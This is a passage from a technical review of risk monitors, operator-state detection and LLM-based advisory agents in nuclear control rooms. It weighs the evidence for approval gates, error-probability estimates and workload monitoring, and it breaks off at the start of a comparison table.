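### How one wrong entry spreads

Suppose nobody records the pump A outage in the monitor. For the first five days of the week, the monitor shows a core damage frequency of 1 × 10⁻⁵ when the true figure is 6 × 10⁻⁵. On the sixth day, a planner checks whether an emergency generator can be taken out of service for two days. The monitor still lists pump A as available, so it gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, a ratio of 1.5, and the planner approves the job as green. With pump A out, the true frequency is 3 × 10⁻⁴, a ratio of 30. That is in the red band, which the plant should never enter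 voluntarily.

The NRC calls the gap between the true added risk and the plant's estimate the risk deficit. For this week:

- True added risk: (5 × 10⁻⁵ × 5/365) + (2.9 × 10⁻⁴ × 2/365) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁶
- Monitor's estimate: 5 × 10⁻⁶ × 2/365 ≈ 0.03 × 10⁻⁶
- Risk deficit: about 2.2 × 10⁻⁶

About 70% of the true added risk comes from the last two days, when the planner based a new decision on the old error. The NRC notes that failing to assess a risk may not raise it much directly. The danger is that people won't hurry to end a condition they haven't recognised.

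The mistake also affects other outputs. Risk monitors can rank equipment by how much its loss would raise the risk, and with pump A wrongly listed as available, pump B would rank too low. Staff might then leave pump B without signs and barriers. An always-on agent that uses the same entry could advise the operator to start pump A during an emergency.

This mistake is particularly easy to make with shared equipment. At the two-reactor plant, the models for the two units do not exchange data, so someone who takes a shared system out of service has to record the change in both. A faulty sensor could similarly corrupt an automatic entry. Correcting the entry fixes the current estimate, but someone also has to recalculate the cumulative total and review any job the plant approved while the entry was wrong.

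### Monitors that learn from sensor patterns

A learned monitor, such as the neural network in NuHF-Claw (the control-room design from the first section), recognises events from patterns in the telemetry. Engineers train it on recorded or simulated events labelled, for example, "pump trip" or "pipe leak", until it can match a new pattern to the right label. It needs no fault tree, and it might detect a failing pump before anyone updates a risk monitor.

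A network can misdiagnose an event when the plant is in conditions its training data didn't cover. Suppose engineers trained it only on events with both pumps available. In those examples, pump B trips, pump A starts automatically, and the flow dips and recovers. If pump B trips while pump A is out of service, the flow keeps falling. The closest match in the training data might be a large leak, so the network could report one, and an agent that trusted it would guide the operator to the wrong procedure.

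A high confidence score is little protection against a wrong label, because the right label might not be on the classifier's list. A typical classifier gives each label a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. Only the differences between the raw scores affect the result, so raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the top label about 94%, and so do −6, −9 and −10. The 94% means only that this label scored much better than the others on the list.

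A PRA handles a new combination of outages better because it calculates the result from the plant's logic. Twenty components that can each be in or out of service have more than a million possible combinations. That is too many to simulate every kind of event in each one, but a fault tree can evaluate any of them without earlier examples. A PRA doesn't account for failures or connections that were left out of it, and it can't replace the classifier because it can't identify an event from telemetry.

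Engineers can reduce the classifier's problem by giving it the plant configuration as an input and training it on many different outages. They can also add a separate check that measures how far the current telemetry is from anything in the training data and withholds the diagnosis when that distance exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is too strict, the agent gives no diagnosis during maintenance jobs, when the plant has the least redundancy and a diagnosis might be most useful. A threshold that is too loose fails to block some diagnoses that are confident but wrong.

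Recent research has concentrated on feeding better equipment data into the risk model. A review by Zhang, Xu and colleagues describes a 2023 framework that uses predictions of equipment health to update failure probabilities, tested on a simplified PRA, and a 2020 method for handling uncertainty in the risk model, tested on a component cooling water system. Both tests suggest that a risk model can use changing or uncertain data. As the review describes them, they did not measure how often a classifier identifies the right event in a configuration missing from its training, such as when pump A is out.

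Engineers could measure that rate by withholding whole configurations from training, for example by training the network on events with both pumps available and testing it only on events with pump A out. A random split of the simulated events would be a much easier test, because nearly identical events would end up in both the training and test sets.

### Whether the human error terms change

Risk monitors take fixed human error probabilities (HEPs) from the PRA. In an example from Knudsen and Smith, a safety system might fail as soon as the plant needs it, or hours later, when the reactor is producing less heat and the operators have more time. A traditional PRA uses the same HEP for both cases. Knudsen and Smith propose recalculating the HEP in a simulation of the accident, but the result, like HUNTER's, describes a simulated crew.

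The software could accept a changing human error probability (HEP). Weglian notes that a configuration change can give a basic event a new probability, as well as set it to TRUE or FALSE. But at the plant Moreno and colleagues studied, users enter components, alignments, environmental conditions and tests or activities, none of which describes how tired or busy the crew is. Weglian also says that risk management actions should reduce the actual risk even when they leave the calculated risk unchanged. A crew that has just rehearsed starting the backup cooling may therefore have the same HEP in the model as a crew that hasn't.

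An always-on agent could in principle supply the missing update. Suppose that half of the 6 × 10⁻⁵ with pump A out comes from cutsets in which the crew fails to start the backup cooling, with an HEP of 0.02. If a tired crew has an HEP of 0.06, that half triples and the total rises to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The ratio goes from 6 to 12, and the plant moves from yellow to orange. Over a twelve-hour shift, the tired crew adds only about 8 × 10⁻⁸ to the cumulative total, which a utility that relied only on cumulative thresholds would hardly notice.

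The same calculation also calls for caution, because careful analysts can disagree about an HEP by more than a factor of three. A shift from yellow to orange might result only from a doubtful fatigue rating. The agent would have to show which rating had changed and let the crew correct it.

Once pump B trips, the agent needs the conditional core damage probability instead of a frequency. Post-event analysts calculate this probability weeks later. To be useful during the event, the agent would have to calculate it from the current plant configuration, the time left to act, and the human error probability (HEP) for the crew on shift.

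It could do this only for human failures already in the model. The May 2026 edition of the NRC's inspection procedure describes a site that had added two diesel generators, whose controller normally required both to be running. To use only one, the operators had to override the controller and take extra steps. The plant's PRA counted one generator as enough but did not include the chance that the operators would fail to override the controller. An agent that updated every HEP in that model would still have missed this failure.

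## Can a monitor tell what state the operators are in?

An agent can adjust the human error probability (HEP) for the crew on shift only if it can at least roughly estimate the crew's state. It can record what operators do and how their bodies respond, but it has to infer tiredness, overload or confusion from those records. In simulators, researchers can infer workload moderately well. They have much weaker evidence that a monitor can detect a misunderstanding or warn of an error before it happens.

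An agent watching the night-shift operator who opened the wrong pump's screen could draw on three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it contains | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of behaviour | Clicks, screens opened, alarms acknowledged, response times | Whether the operator is lost, overloaded or double-checking |
| Body signals | Gaze, pupil size, heart rhythm, skin conductance, brain activity | Effort, stress, fatigue and understanding |
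| A simulated operator | The steps and timing expected of a typical person | Everything about the person on shift |

### Clicks and response times

Behaviour is the easiest of these to collect, because digital control systems already log much of it. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) used such logs to predict whether people would handle an alarm correctly. The researchers recruited 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant through three faults, and analysed data from 87. Their better model caught 78% of the failures, and 84% of its failure predictions were right.

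A live agent would probably do worse. The two strongest predictors were the number of alarms and which fault the person faced, and both mainly describe the plant. The time people took to make their first move had no predictive value. The model also used totals from the whole scenario. In the hardest scenario, failure meant triggering the reactor's very high temperature alarm, so the alarm count could include alarms that sounded because the person was already failing. To show that the model can foresee errors, researchers would have to cut off each log a few minutes before the failure and predict from what was left.

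Slowness is another possible clue to an operator's state. *InSight-R* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tracked the clicks and cursor movements of six graduate students on a reactor simulator. The students made errors on twelve routes through the screens, and seven of those routes took relatively long to complete. A monitor that checked only for slowness would have missed the other five, and it would also have flagged people who were slow because they were careful.

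### Signals from the body

Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, tried to measure understanding more directly. Situation awareness is noticing what matters, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Thirty-one people wore six kinds of sensor while doing simplified piloting tasks. The experimenters froze the simulation 12 times and asked 18 yes-or-no questions each time, such as whether a fuel tank was filling or emptying.

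A model that combined all six sensors explained 41% of the variation in total scores on trials not used to train it. It explained 29% of the variation in comprehension scores, and a simpler model explained none. If the night-shift operator forgot that pump A was out, the failure was in comprehension. Smith and colleagues conclude that body signals carry information about awareness but may not yet be useful for real-time interventions.

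Data from the machine and its controls may indicate an operator's workload better than body signals do. *Continuous Assessment of Mental Workload During Complex Human–Machine Interaction* (Roques, Keriven Serpollet and colleagues, 2025) studied nine professional helicopter pilots in a highly realistic simulator, though the data from two were lost because of faulty sensors. The pilots rated their own workload aloud at key moments, and a model classified those moments as high or low workload. Given one high-workload moment and one low-workload moment, the model would rank them correctly about 84% of the time. Data from the helicopter and its controls predicted workload better than heart, breathing and eye data did.

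That is encouraging for plants, since operators would not have to wear sensors. But a helicopter pilot moves the controls constantly, whereas a control-room operator may sit still while thinking hard. The model seemed less accurate when the flight data did not reflect what made a task difficult.

Roques and colleagues also asked two instructors to predict the pilots' workload. Models fitted to those predictions did worse, which suggests that the instructors could not predict precisely what the pilots would feel. An offline analyst who rates the stress of a future crew has the same difficulty, so live measurement could provide information that human reliability analysis lacks.

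For *Eye-Tracking Evidence for TACOM-Based Assessment of Procedural Task Complexity*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 21 graduate students on a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces the functions of a whole control room. Eye movements accounted for 54% of the variation in how complex the procedures were. The researchers averaged all the students' data for each procedure, so the result applies to procedures and can't be used to identify a struggling student.

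Movement, equipment and cockpit constraints still limit physiological monitoring in real flight, according to a 2026 review, *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts*. Different states also call for different help. Hamann (2026) makes this point in *Windows into the mind* about pilots, who may be startled, bored, overworked or ill. An alert might rouse a bored operator but would add to an overloaded one's burden. An agent with only a single score for "poor state" could not tell whether an alert would help.

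### What a cognitive twin predicts

NuHF-Claw's simulated operator is a "cognitive twin". It uses ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking, to predict what a typical person would do. It does not observe the individual on shift, so it makes the same prediction for a well-rested operator and one with a fever unless someone supplies different inputs.

*A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) describes simulated control-room operators driven by language models. It also reports that real operators of a high-temperature reactor worked through scenarios and filled in questionnaires about workload and awareness. Such data can bring the simulation closer to how crews usually respond, but a real operator may still respond differently on a particular night.

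The twin could serve as a baseline. If it predicts that a step will take 20 seconds and the operator has spent 90, something unusual may be happening. The agent still has to work out whether the operator is confused, is talking to a colleague or has noticed a problem that the twin's procedure doesn't cover.

### Predicting a questionnaire score

*A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes DBML-SA, a system that estimates situation awareness in nuclear control rooms. It predicted a questionnaire score with a mean error of 13.8%.

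Experts read 212 event reports from Chinese nuclear plants, covering 2007 to 2021, and rated eleven performance influencing factors in each, including training, teamwork and stress. Chen and colleagues used these ratings and further expert judgement to build a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that updates probabilities as new evidence arrives. They then ran a 25-minute simulation of a ruptured steam generator tube with 41 participants, 33 of them licensed operators, in teams of two or three. Changes in skin conductance updated the network's estimate of stress, and changes in pupil size updated its estimate of attention.

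The second part is a small neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. It takes the eleven factors as inputs and predicts answers to the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a questionnaire in which operators rate their own awareness after the task. The 13.8% is the average error in the overall score. The error for parts of the score ranged from 1.6% for comprehension to 19.6% for demands on attention.

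A percentage error is hard to interpret unless you know how much the scores vary. Two of the networks that Chen and colleagues compared had almost the same error, 14.3% and 14.8%, but the first accounted for 83% of the variation in scores and the second for only 34%. If most operators give similar answers, a model can have a low error just by always predicting a value near the average.

The Bayesian network has a similar weakness. Its estimate of awareness fell only from 0.778 to 0.762 during the accident. The estimate stayed within about 2% of the operators' scores on a test of what they knew about the plant, but those scores ranged only from 0.778 to 0.791. A fixed guess of 0.78, chosen with hindsight, would have been closer at all four points in the comparison.

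Agreement with a questionnaire also does not show that the system can foresee errors, which Chen and colleagues did not try to predict. SART measures how well people think they understood the situation. If the night-shift operator firmly believed that pump A was running, they might have rated their awareness as high, and a model that predicted this rating perfectly would then have given no warning.

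The SART questionnaire is still somewhat informative, since people in the formaldehyde experiment who rated their awareness lower were more likely to fail. But people usually fill it in after a task, when they may already know that it went badly. Adding awareness and workload scores also did not improve a simpler model that Amazu and colleagues used to make predictions. It was 84% accurate with the scores and 86% accurate without them.

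The event reports are also limited evidence. Chen and colleagues chose reports that explicitly mentioned errors of perception or comprehension. These can show which conditions accompanied failures, but not how often crews worked under the same conditions without failing. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied later reports from Chinese plants in *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*. They warn that near misses and brief difficulties may be underrepresented because operators often resolve them before they become reportable.

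On a real shift, someone or something would also have to supply the eleven ratings, including one for teamwork. The system's average error was 45% when it predicted the changing factors itself. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the small dataset may have caused overfitting, in which the network learns quirks of its training examples, and that the system may not adapt well to unfamiliar scenarios.

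### Testing on new people

A heart rate that is normal for one operator may be a sign of stress in another. Vogl, O'Brien and St. Onge (2025), in *One size does not fit all*, found that workload models fitted to one person were on average 13% more accurate than models fitted to everyone together. They studied only three people, recording each for roughly seven to eleven hours. To get the same benefit, a plant might need hours of recordings from every operator.

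Otherwise, the monitor has to work on people it has never seen. Researchers can test this by keeping all of a person's data out of training, just as engineers can withhold whole plant configurations when they test a diagnosis network. The main studies here mostly set easier tests:

| Study | Participants | What the model predicted | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazu and colleagues | 87, mostly students | Failure to handle an alarm | Random cases, possibly from people in the training data |
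| Smith and colleagues | 31 adults, few of them pilots | Answers about a simulated flight | Other trials by the same people |
| Roques and colleagues | 7 professional helicopter pilots | Self-rated workload | Other moments from the same pilots |
| Xiao and colleagues | 21 graduate students | Complexity of a procedure | Other procedures by the same people |
| Chen and colleagues | 41, including 33 licensed operators | Self-rated awareness | One sample at a time |

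Leaving out one sample at a time tests a model on a new person only if that person's other samples are also excluded from the training data. Crewmates' samples may also need to be excluded, since the crew shared the same accident and conversation.

Many experiments use students because licensed operators have little time. *Real-Time Fatigue Monitoring Using sEMG and HRV Sensors for Industrial Operators*, a 2026 study aimed partly at nuclear control rooms, recruited 23 male students with an average age under 20. It cautions that students' fitness and nervous-system responses differ fundamentally from those of licensed operators.

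The NRC ran one of its workload experiments with formerly licensed operators on a full-scope simulator. *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, a reanalysis of three NRC experiments, defends the use of novices. One of those experiments used 71 students (average age 20), and another used 18 experts (average age 46). Testing students may be enough to show which measures respond to workload, but a plant would still need to know how often the monitor raises false alerts about its own experienced staff.

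### When overload is rare

Even a good detector can give mostly false alerts if the condition it looks for is rare. A 12-hour shift has 720 one-minute windows. Suppose the operator is overloaded in 1% of them, and a detector flags 90% of the overloaded windows but also 5% of the others:

- Overloaded windows: 720 × 0.01 = 7.2
- True alerts: 7.2 × 0.90 ≈ 6
- False alerts: 712.8 × 0.05 ≈ 36
- Share of alerts that are right: 6.5 / (6.5 + 35.6) ≈ 15%

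The operator would get an alert about every 17 minutes, and roughly five out of six would be wrong. For half the alerts to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

The same arithmetic applies to the results from the formaldehyde plant, where about 28% of the test cases were failures and 84% of the model's failure predictions were right. If only 1% of cases were failures, and the model caught failures and raised false alarms at the same rates as in the test, about 12% of its failure predictions would be right.

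The agent could wait for two flagged windows in a row. If false positives were independent, this would leave about two false alerts per shift. But false positives may cluster, because a loose sensor or an operator with a cold could keep triggering the detector for an hour. Waiting also delays the alert by a minute, and the night-shift operator needed only two minutes to find the right screen and restart the pump.

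Whether 15% is acceptable depends on what the agent does with an alert. A mistake does little harm if the agent delays a routine message by a few minutes, but interrupting the operator 42 times a shift may itself cause overload.

### What fatigue detection has achieved

Drowsiness is easier to detect than misunderstanding because it shows in the eyelids, and companies already monitor it in working vehicles. Fitzharris, Liu and colleagues studied an Australian truck fleet in *The Relative Importance of Real-Time In-Cab and External Feedback in Managing Fatigue in Real-World Commercial Transport Operations* (2017). Cameras first recorded signs of fatigue without alerting anyone. When the system began to warn drivers with sounds and vibrations, fatigue events fell by 66%. When staff at a monitoring centre also reviewed the events and managers contacted the drivers, the reduction reached 95%.

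This is good evidence that live monitoring can change what happens on the job. But the researchers compared successive periods, so other changes in the fleet could have contributed, and they counted fatigue events rather than crashes. The result also doesn't directly apply to a control-room operator who is awake but mistaken about pump A.

### Consent and misuse

The largest reduction in the truck fleet came when the employer learned which drivers were tired. An operator may reasonably worry that the same information will affect their shifts, promotion or licence. Asking for consent does not resolve this, because European data protection authorities consider that employees can rarely refuse an employer freely.

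Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices both classify fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. The Act gives the example of detecting tiredness in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. A system that only detects fatigue therefore falls outside the ban, although privacy law still applies.

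Stress monitoring is harder to justify because the safety exception is narrow under the guidelines and does not cover general monitoring of stress levels at work. A plant that wanted to estimate stress from skin conductance, as DBML-SA does, would need to tie it to a specific safety need. Using only behaviour would not automatically avoid the ban, because the guidelines classify the way a person types as biometric data.

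Monitoring may also change how people behave. Ravid, White and colleagues pooled 94 samples in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (2022). On average, monitoring slightly increased stress and did not improve performance. Most of that monitoring measured productivity, so a system that only helps tired operators might have different effects.

It is harder to establish whether watched staff report fewer errors, since reports can fall either because people make fewer mistakes or because they hide more of them. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson found that hospital nursing units with more supportive managers had higher recorded rates of drug errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them. If operators thought the monitor's data could be used to punish them, they might report fewer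 of their errors.

International aviation rules address this by requiring airlines' flight-data analysis programmes to be non-punitive and to protect the people the data comes from. A plant could adopt the same rule, and could delete individual readings after the shift unless the operator agrees to keep them. This matters for safety because an operator's own account may be the only record of a mistake that doesn't show up in the telemetry.

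## How does an always-on agent decide to intervene, and has this been shown to work?

An agent that can estimate the condition of the plant and the crew still needs a rule for when to intervene. NuHF-Claw, the control-room design from the first section, calculates how likely the operator is to fail and gives the AI less freedom as that probability rises. Its developers have shown that the parts can run on simulator data and that the estimates of task time and workload look plausible, but not that the rule leads to good decisions or that crews perform better with the agent. Groups in South Korea and the United States have built more limited agents, and their tests are easier to interpret.

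### One event, from telemetry to advice

The NuHF-Claw case study used a full-scope simulator of the HTR-PM600, a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. In the simulated event, the generator loses its connection to a 6-kilovolt busbar, a conductor that distributes power inside the plant. The operators then work through the reactor shutdown procedures.

The agent first has to recognise the event. It does this with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of neural network for data recorded over time, which labelled this event correctly from measurements such as thermal power, helium blower speed and the water level in the condenser. *AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier network that was trained on seven simulated scenarios and identified the initial fault with 100% accuracy. Neither result covers the harder case of a plant configuration missing from the training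 data.

The agent then turns the written procedure into clicks using AutoGraph, a map of the control-room screens. The map records the name and position of each button or reading, and its links show which screen opens which. The agent finds the item named in a procedure step and traces the route to it. The first shutdown step, cutting power to about half, takes three clicks and typing "50". Inserting the control rods takes five clicks. One sequence of valve checks takes 11 interactions, and the developers expect operators to lose track of the screen or forget a step there. The agent could offer a shortcut at a point like this.

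Xiao and colleagues built their map of the screens by hand, for selected panels, using logged clicks and the simulator's layout. If a software update moved a button, the agent could send the operator to the wrong place until someone corrected the map.

The next step is to estimate how long the operator needs. A large language model converts the click path into a program for ACT-R, the model of human thinking behind the agent's cognitive twin. The program simulates an operator searching for each button, recalling the next step and moving the mouse. In an AutoGraph example, the simulated operator took 37 seconds to check a single pressure reading. Comparing the time required with the time available gives Pt, the time part of the human error probability (HEP).

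KRAIL, the language-model tool that automates part of IDHEAS-ECA, estimates Pc, the cognitive part of the human-error probability. Four language-model agents describe the task, its context, the mental work involved and any time limits. KRAIL then matches that description to categories in the NRC's human-error data and looks up a probability.

A Bayesian network combines Pt, Pc, the twin's estimates of workload and confusion, and the severity of the performance influencing factors into a single "action risk probability". The safety gate compares this probability with a set margin to choose between navigation help and a suggestion that needs the operator's approval.

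These inputs cover the operator and the task, but not the chance that the agent itself is wrong. If the neural network mistook the trip of pump B in the made-up plant for a leak, the risk score would still be low for a rested operator with plenty of time, so the gate would let the agent guide them through the wrong procedure.

The rule also has a problem when the risk is high, because it relies on approval from an operator the agent has just judged likely to make a mistake. The approval is still useful, since the operator may know something the agent doesn't. But a tired operator who has misunderstood the event is a weaker check than a rested colleague seeing it for the first time.

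### What a 150-second wait could cost

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *KRAIL* that the tool takes about 100 seconds on average, with a maximum under 150 seconds. The following calculation illustrates how that delay could affect a crew. It holds the available time fixed and is not a result from the case study.

NuHF-Claw assumes that the required time follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. A parameter called sigma sets the spread, and the developers use 0.28, citing NRC guidance. Suppose the median crew needs 10 minutes and the plant allows 15:

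Pt = 1 − Φ(ln(15/10) / 0.28) = 1 − Φ(1.45) ≈ 0.07

Here Φ(1.45) is the share of a bell curve that lies below 1.45 standard deviations above the mean. About 7% of crews would run out of time. Now suppose the crew waits 150 seconds for the agent before starting work, which leaves 12.5 minutes:

Pt = 1 − Φ(ln(12.5/10) / 0.28) = 1 − Φ(0.80) ≈ 0.21

The wait has tripled the chance of running out of time. Even KRAIL's average of 100 seconds would raise it to about 15%.

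The advice could make up for the delay by speeding up the crew's work. After a 150-second wait, it would have to cut the median time by 100 seconds, from 10 minutes to 8 minutes 20 seconds, to bring Pt back to 7%. Saving the crew one 37-second check would not be nearly enough.

The agent is designed to run alongside the operator, so the crew can keep working while KRAIL calculates. But KRAIL's estimate describes the situation when the calculation began, and the crew may have finished several steps since then. Before the gate combines the two probabilities, the agent should recalculate Pt from the remaining steps and time.

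The assumed spread matters about as much as the delay. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024), an overview of the NRC's current methods, reports that a lognormal distribution generally fits operators' response times better than the alternatives, but that the spread is large for control-room jobs that take less than about 20 minutes. Chang measures the spread with an error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. A sigma of 0.28 gives an error factor of about 1.6, so only one crew in twenty would need more than 16 minutes for a job with a median time of 10 minutes. Chang suggests that two is a reasonable bound for long jobs, and one set of experiments on operators produced factors as high as six.

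| Error factor | Pt with 15 minutes left | Pt with 12.5 minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (NuHF-Claw's assumption) | 7% | 21% |
| 2 | 17% | 30% |
| 6 | 35% | 42% |

A factor of six probably overstates Pt because the experiments included crews that lost time through mental errors, such as starting the wrong procedure, and IDHEAS counts those errors under Pc. A factor of two is easier to defend, and it matches the spread that Hunter and colleagues chose as their best estimate for feed and bleed. That factor more than doubles the risk before the agent causes any delay.

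*Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, a 2024 paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, also cautions that a single figure for the required time can hide the risk from differences between crews and plant conditions. *ATIM* (2026), a timing model that builds on ACT-R, uses data to calibrate how screen features affect the operator's speed. That could improve the estimate of the median time, but a plant would still need to know how much its own crews vary.

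Chang treats fixed values for the available time as an interim solution, because operators can change that time, for example by adjusting the feedwater flow. An agent that gave advice about feedwater could therefore change the available time used in its own calculation.

### How far to trust the cognitive estimate

In KRAIL's original form, a user types a description of the case and chooses which kind of factor to analyse: how familiar the scenario is, how good the information is, or how complex the task is. An expert then accepts or corrects the categories before the software looks up the probability. NuHF-Claw's description of this step includes no expert, and nobody on shift would be free to do this during an emergency.

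The accuracy test was also easier than live use. Xiao and colleagues prepared 96 test examples from published human-error data, with help from a language model and experts. They counted an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the model's top five. Even with five worked examples, the model missed the right performance influencing factor in 11% to 28% of cases, depending on the kind of factor. A live agent has to act on one answer, so its error rate would probably be higher.

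Choosing the wrong category can change the estimated probability of error more than 150-fold. In the NRC data that KRAIL draws on, the chance that an operator dismisses critical information while assessing an emergency is 0.0016 if the operator has no misleading expectation and 0.25 if the operator has one. A night-shift operator who believed pump A was running would belong in the second group and one who merely clicked the wrong tab would belong in the first, but their click logs could be identical.

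### What the case study measured

It isn't clear how many people took part in the NuHF-Claw experiment. Its description lists three graduate students (two master's and one doctoral), but the discussion of the results refers to cursor data from six participants. Each participant spent 20 to 40 minutes on the shutdown procedures, so three people could have produced at most two hours of data, but the developers report about three.

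The AutoGraph experiment did have six students, with the same session length, about three hours of data and a similar reward for finishing fastest. Some of its data or wording may have carried over into the NuHF-Claw paper, which doesn't explain the mismatch. This matters because the AutoGraph students only looked up readings (29 in five sets), a much simpler task than shutting down a reactor.

The strongest result is that, according to the developers, the times ACT-R predicted closely matched the cursor data. They don't publish the two sets of times or the size of the error, so a reader can't tell whether the predictions were typically off by 5% or by 50%. The result supports using the twin to compare procedures or find slow steps, but it doesn't establish that the twin is accurate enough to predict whether a particular crew will meet a deadline.

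The cognitive twin also estimated workload for three operator roles, using the six scales of a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. The first operator, who handled most of the emergency, scored 55.83 out of 100, and the other two scored 33.33 and 36.67. On time pressure alone, the first operator scored 100, against 20 for the others. The ranking is plausible, and the developers say that the participants' own questionnaires supported it. They also report that the model explained more than 90% of the variation, but they give neither the questionnaire scores nor the number of data points. With so few people, a model could do well on that measure just by separating the busy role from the two quieter ones.

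The AutoGraph experiment provides a rough check on the error probabilities. Xiao and colleagues saw two errors in looking up one reading, then used ACT-R and IDHEAS-ECA to estimate a human error probability (HEP) of 0.0082 for that task. If each of the six students looked up the reading once, the observed error rate was one in three, about forty times the estimate. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because the researchers picked the task because people had got it wrong, and students racing for a reward are not licensed operators. Still, the experiment gives no evidence that the estimate was right for these participants.

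The evidence is weakest for the gate. The NuHF-Claw paper gives no numerical threshold for switching from navigation help to a suggestion that needs approval. It also doesn't report what the gate allowed or blocked during the sessions, or compare crews with and without the agent. The results describe only what the developers designed the gate to do, though the developers conclude that NuHF-Claw can restrain unsafe recommendations. By contrast, *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), which describes an assistant for electricity-grid control rooms, reports that the assistant's approval rules held in all 590 runs of the main model.

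The sessions also couldn't show whether the agent would catch a skipped step, because participants tracked their actions on a paper card. They circled each action before doing it and crossed it off afterwards, which the developers say effectively eliminated omissions.

Running the system live would also need further work. In the AutoGraph study, aligning the click log, screen recording and video from one session took nearly eight hours by hand. The NuHF-Claw paper lists faster processing and trials with working control-room crews among its next steps.

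### Agents that always ask first

Researchers at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute use a simpler rule. Their agent can propose a plan in response to an alarm at any time, but it needs the operator's approval to carry the plan out, however low the risk appears.

The institute's earlier agent acted only when an operator typed a request. Han, Yu and Kim (2025), in *Development of an Autonomous Reactor Operation LLM Agent*, added a separate program that monitors the reactor continuously and alerts the agent when something crosses a limit. The language model then summarises the problem and writes a plan that includes the risks and how to undo the steps. The component that writes the plan can't operate the controls. Another component interprets the operator's reply as approval, refusal or a question, and a third sends the commands only after approval. If the operator starts by typing a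 command, the agent skips the separate approval step.

Han and colleagues tested this on a simulator of an integral pressurised-water reactor, a compact design that puts the main cooling equipment inside the reactor vessel. In one scenario, the operator lowered a group of control rods to 69 steps, just below the alarm limit of 70. After approval, the agent raised the rods to 80. In the other, the operator raised reactor power to 102%, and the agent brought it down to about 90%. The agent succeeded in all ten runs of each scenario and never acted before approval.

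These results show the approval sequence working in two simple cases. Even if the runs were independent, ten successes in ten runs would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). These runs provide less evidence than that because they repeated the same scenario, with the language model set to vary its answers as little as possible. The operator also approved every plan, so the experiment didn't test a refusal or an ambiguous reply. It also didn't test whether AI can spot a subtle fault, because detection relied entirely on two fixed thresholds.

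Han and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. The agent handles one incident at a time, so it may delay or miss a new alarm while acting on an earlier one. It also has no dedicated step for checking that an action worked, and closes the incident once it has sent the commands.

A plan can also go out of date between approval and execution. In the pump example, an operator might approve starting pump A just before a maintenance crew isolates it. *Pre-Execution Dual-Gate Verification and Dynamic Procedure Reconfiguration for LLM Agent System* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026) adds two checks to deal with this. The first uses current plant data to test whether each step is possible, for example whether the valve it needs is working. The second applies fixed safety rules, such as a limit on core temperature, and then has a language model assess the wider situation. If a step fails either check, the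 agent rewrites that part of the plan, and the new version goes back for approval and through both checks again.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the design with three scenarios. In one, the plan passes both checks. In another, some equipment is unavailable and the agent substitutes an alternative. In the third, the plant is too unstable for the planned action, so the agent adds steps to stabilise it first. The researchers report no success rates, so the scenarios show how the checks should behave but not how often they work as intended.

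The first check might wrongly pass a tagged-out pump A if the agent couldn't read the tagging system. In the second check, the language model could make the same mistake about the plant as the model that wrote the plan. Only the fixed rules would then protect the plant, and they cover only the dangers that engineers thought to include.

### Explaining a diagnosis without acting on it

PRO-AID, a diagnostic tool from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, leaves the action to people. It compares sensor readings with the laws of physics and uses a language model to explain the result.

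Suppose a heat exchanger carries equal flows of the same liquid on its hot and cold sides. If the hot side cools by 50 degrees, the cold side should warm by about 50 degrees, ignoring losses. If the sensors show the cold side warming by 50 degrees but the hot side cooling by only 40, the difference between the predicted and measured values is called a residual. One residual can't identify the fault, because any of several sensors or the heat exchanger itself could be responsible. PRO-AID therefore calculates many residuals, each involving a different set of sensors and components, and looks for a fault that would produce the observed pattern.

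*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) reports the only one of these tests to use real process equipment, a working liquid-sodium loop at Argonne. The facility's operators added a false 10 °C to one temperature sensor's reading. About a minute later, five residuals involving that sensor moved away from zero, and PRO-AID identified it as faulty. The delay came from waiting until the change was too large to be noise.

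GPT-4 then explained which residuals had changed and why the other possible faults didn't fit. The physics model makes the diagnosis, so a mistake by GPT-4 can't change it, but a wrong explanation could still mislead an operator. PRO-AID can also detect faulty sensors. The published design of NuHF-Claw's network has no comparable check, so the network might treat a faulty sensor's reading as a real change in the plant.

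The experiment covered one artificial fault, and Dave and colleagues did not measure whether the explanation helped anyone make a better decision. Argonne now says that PRO-AID has also diagnosed faults on several light-water reactors. The laboratory mentions studies with nuclear operators on a full-scope simulator and equipment monitoring with data from two American utilities, but its summary gives no figures for operator performance.

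The designs differ in what they let the AI do and in how much of that their developers tested:

| Design | What the agent may do | Where researchers tested it | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
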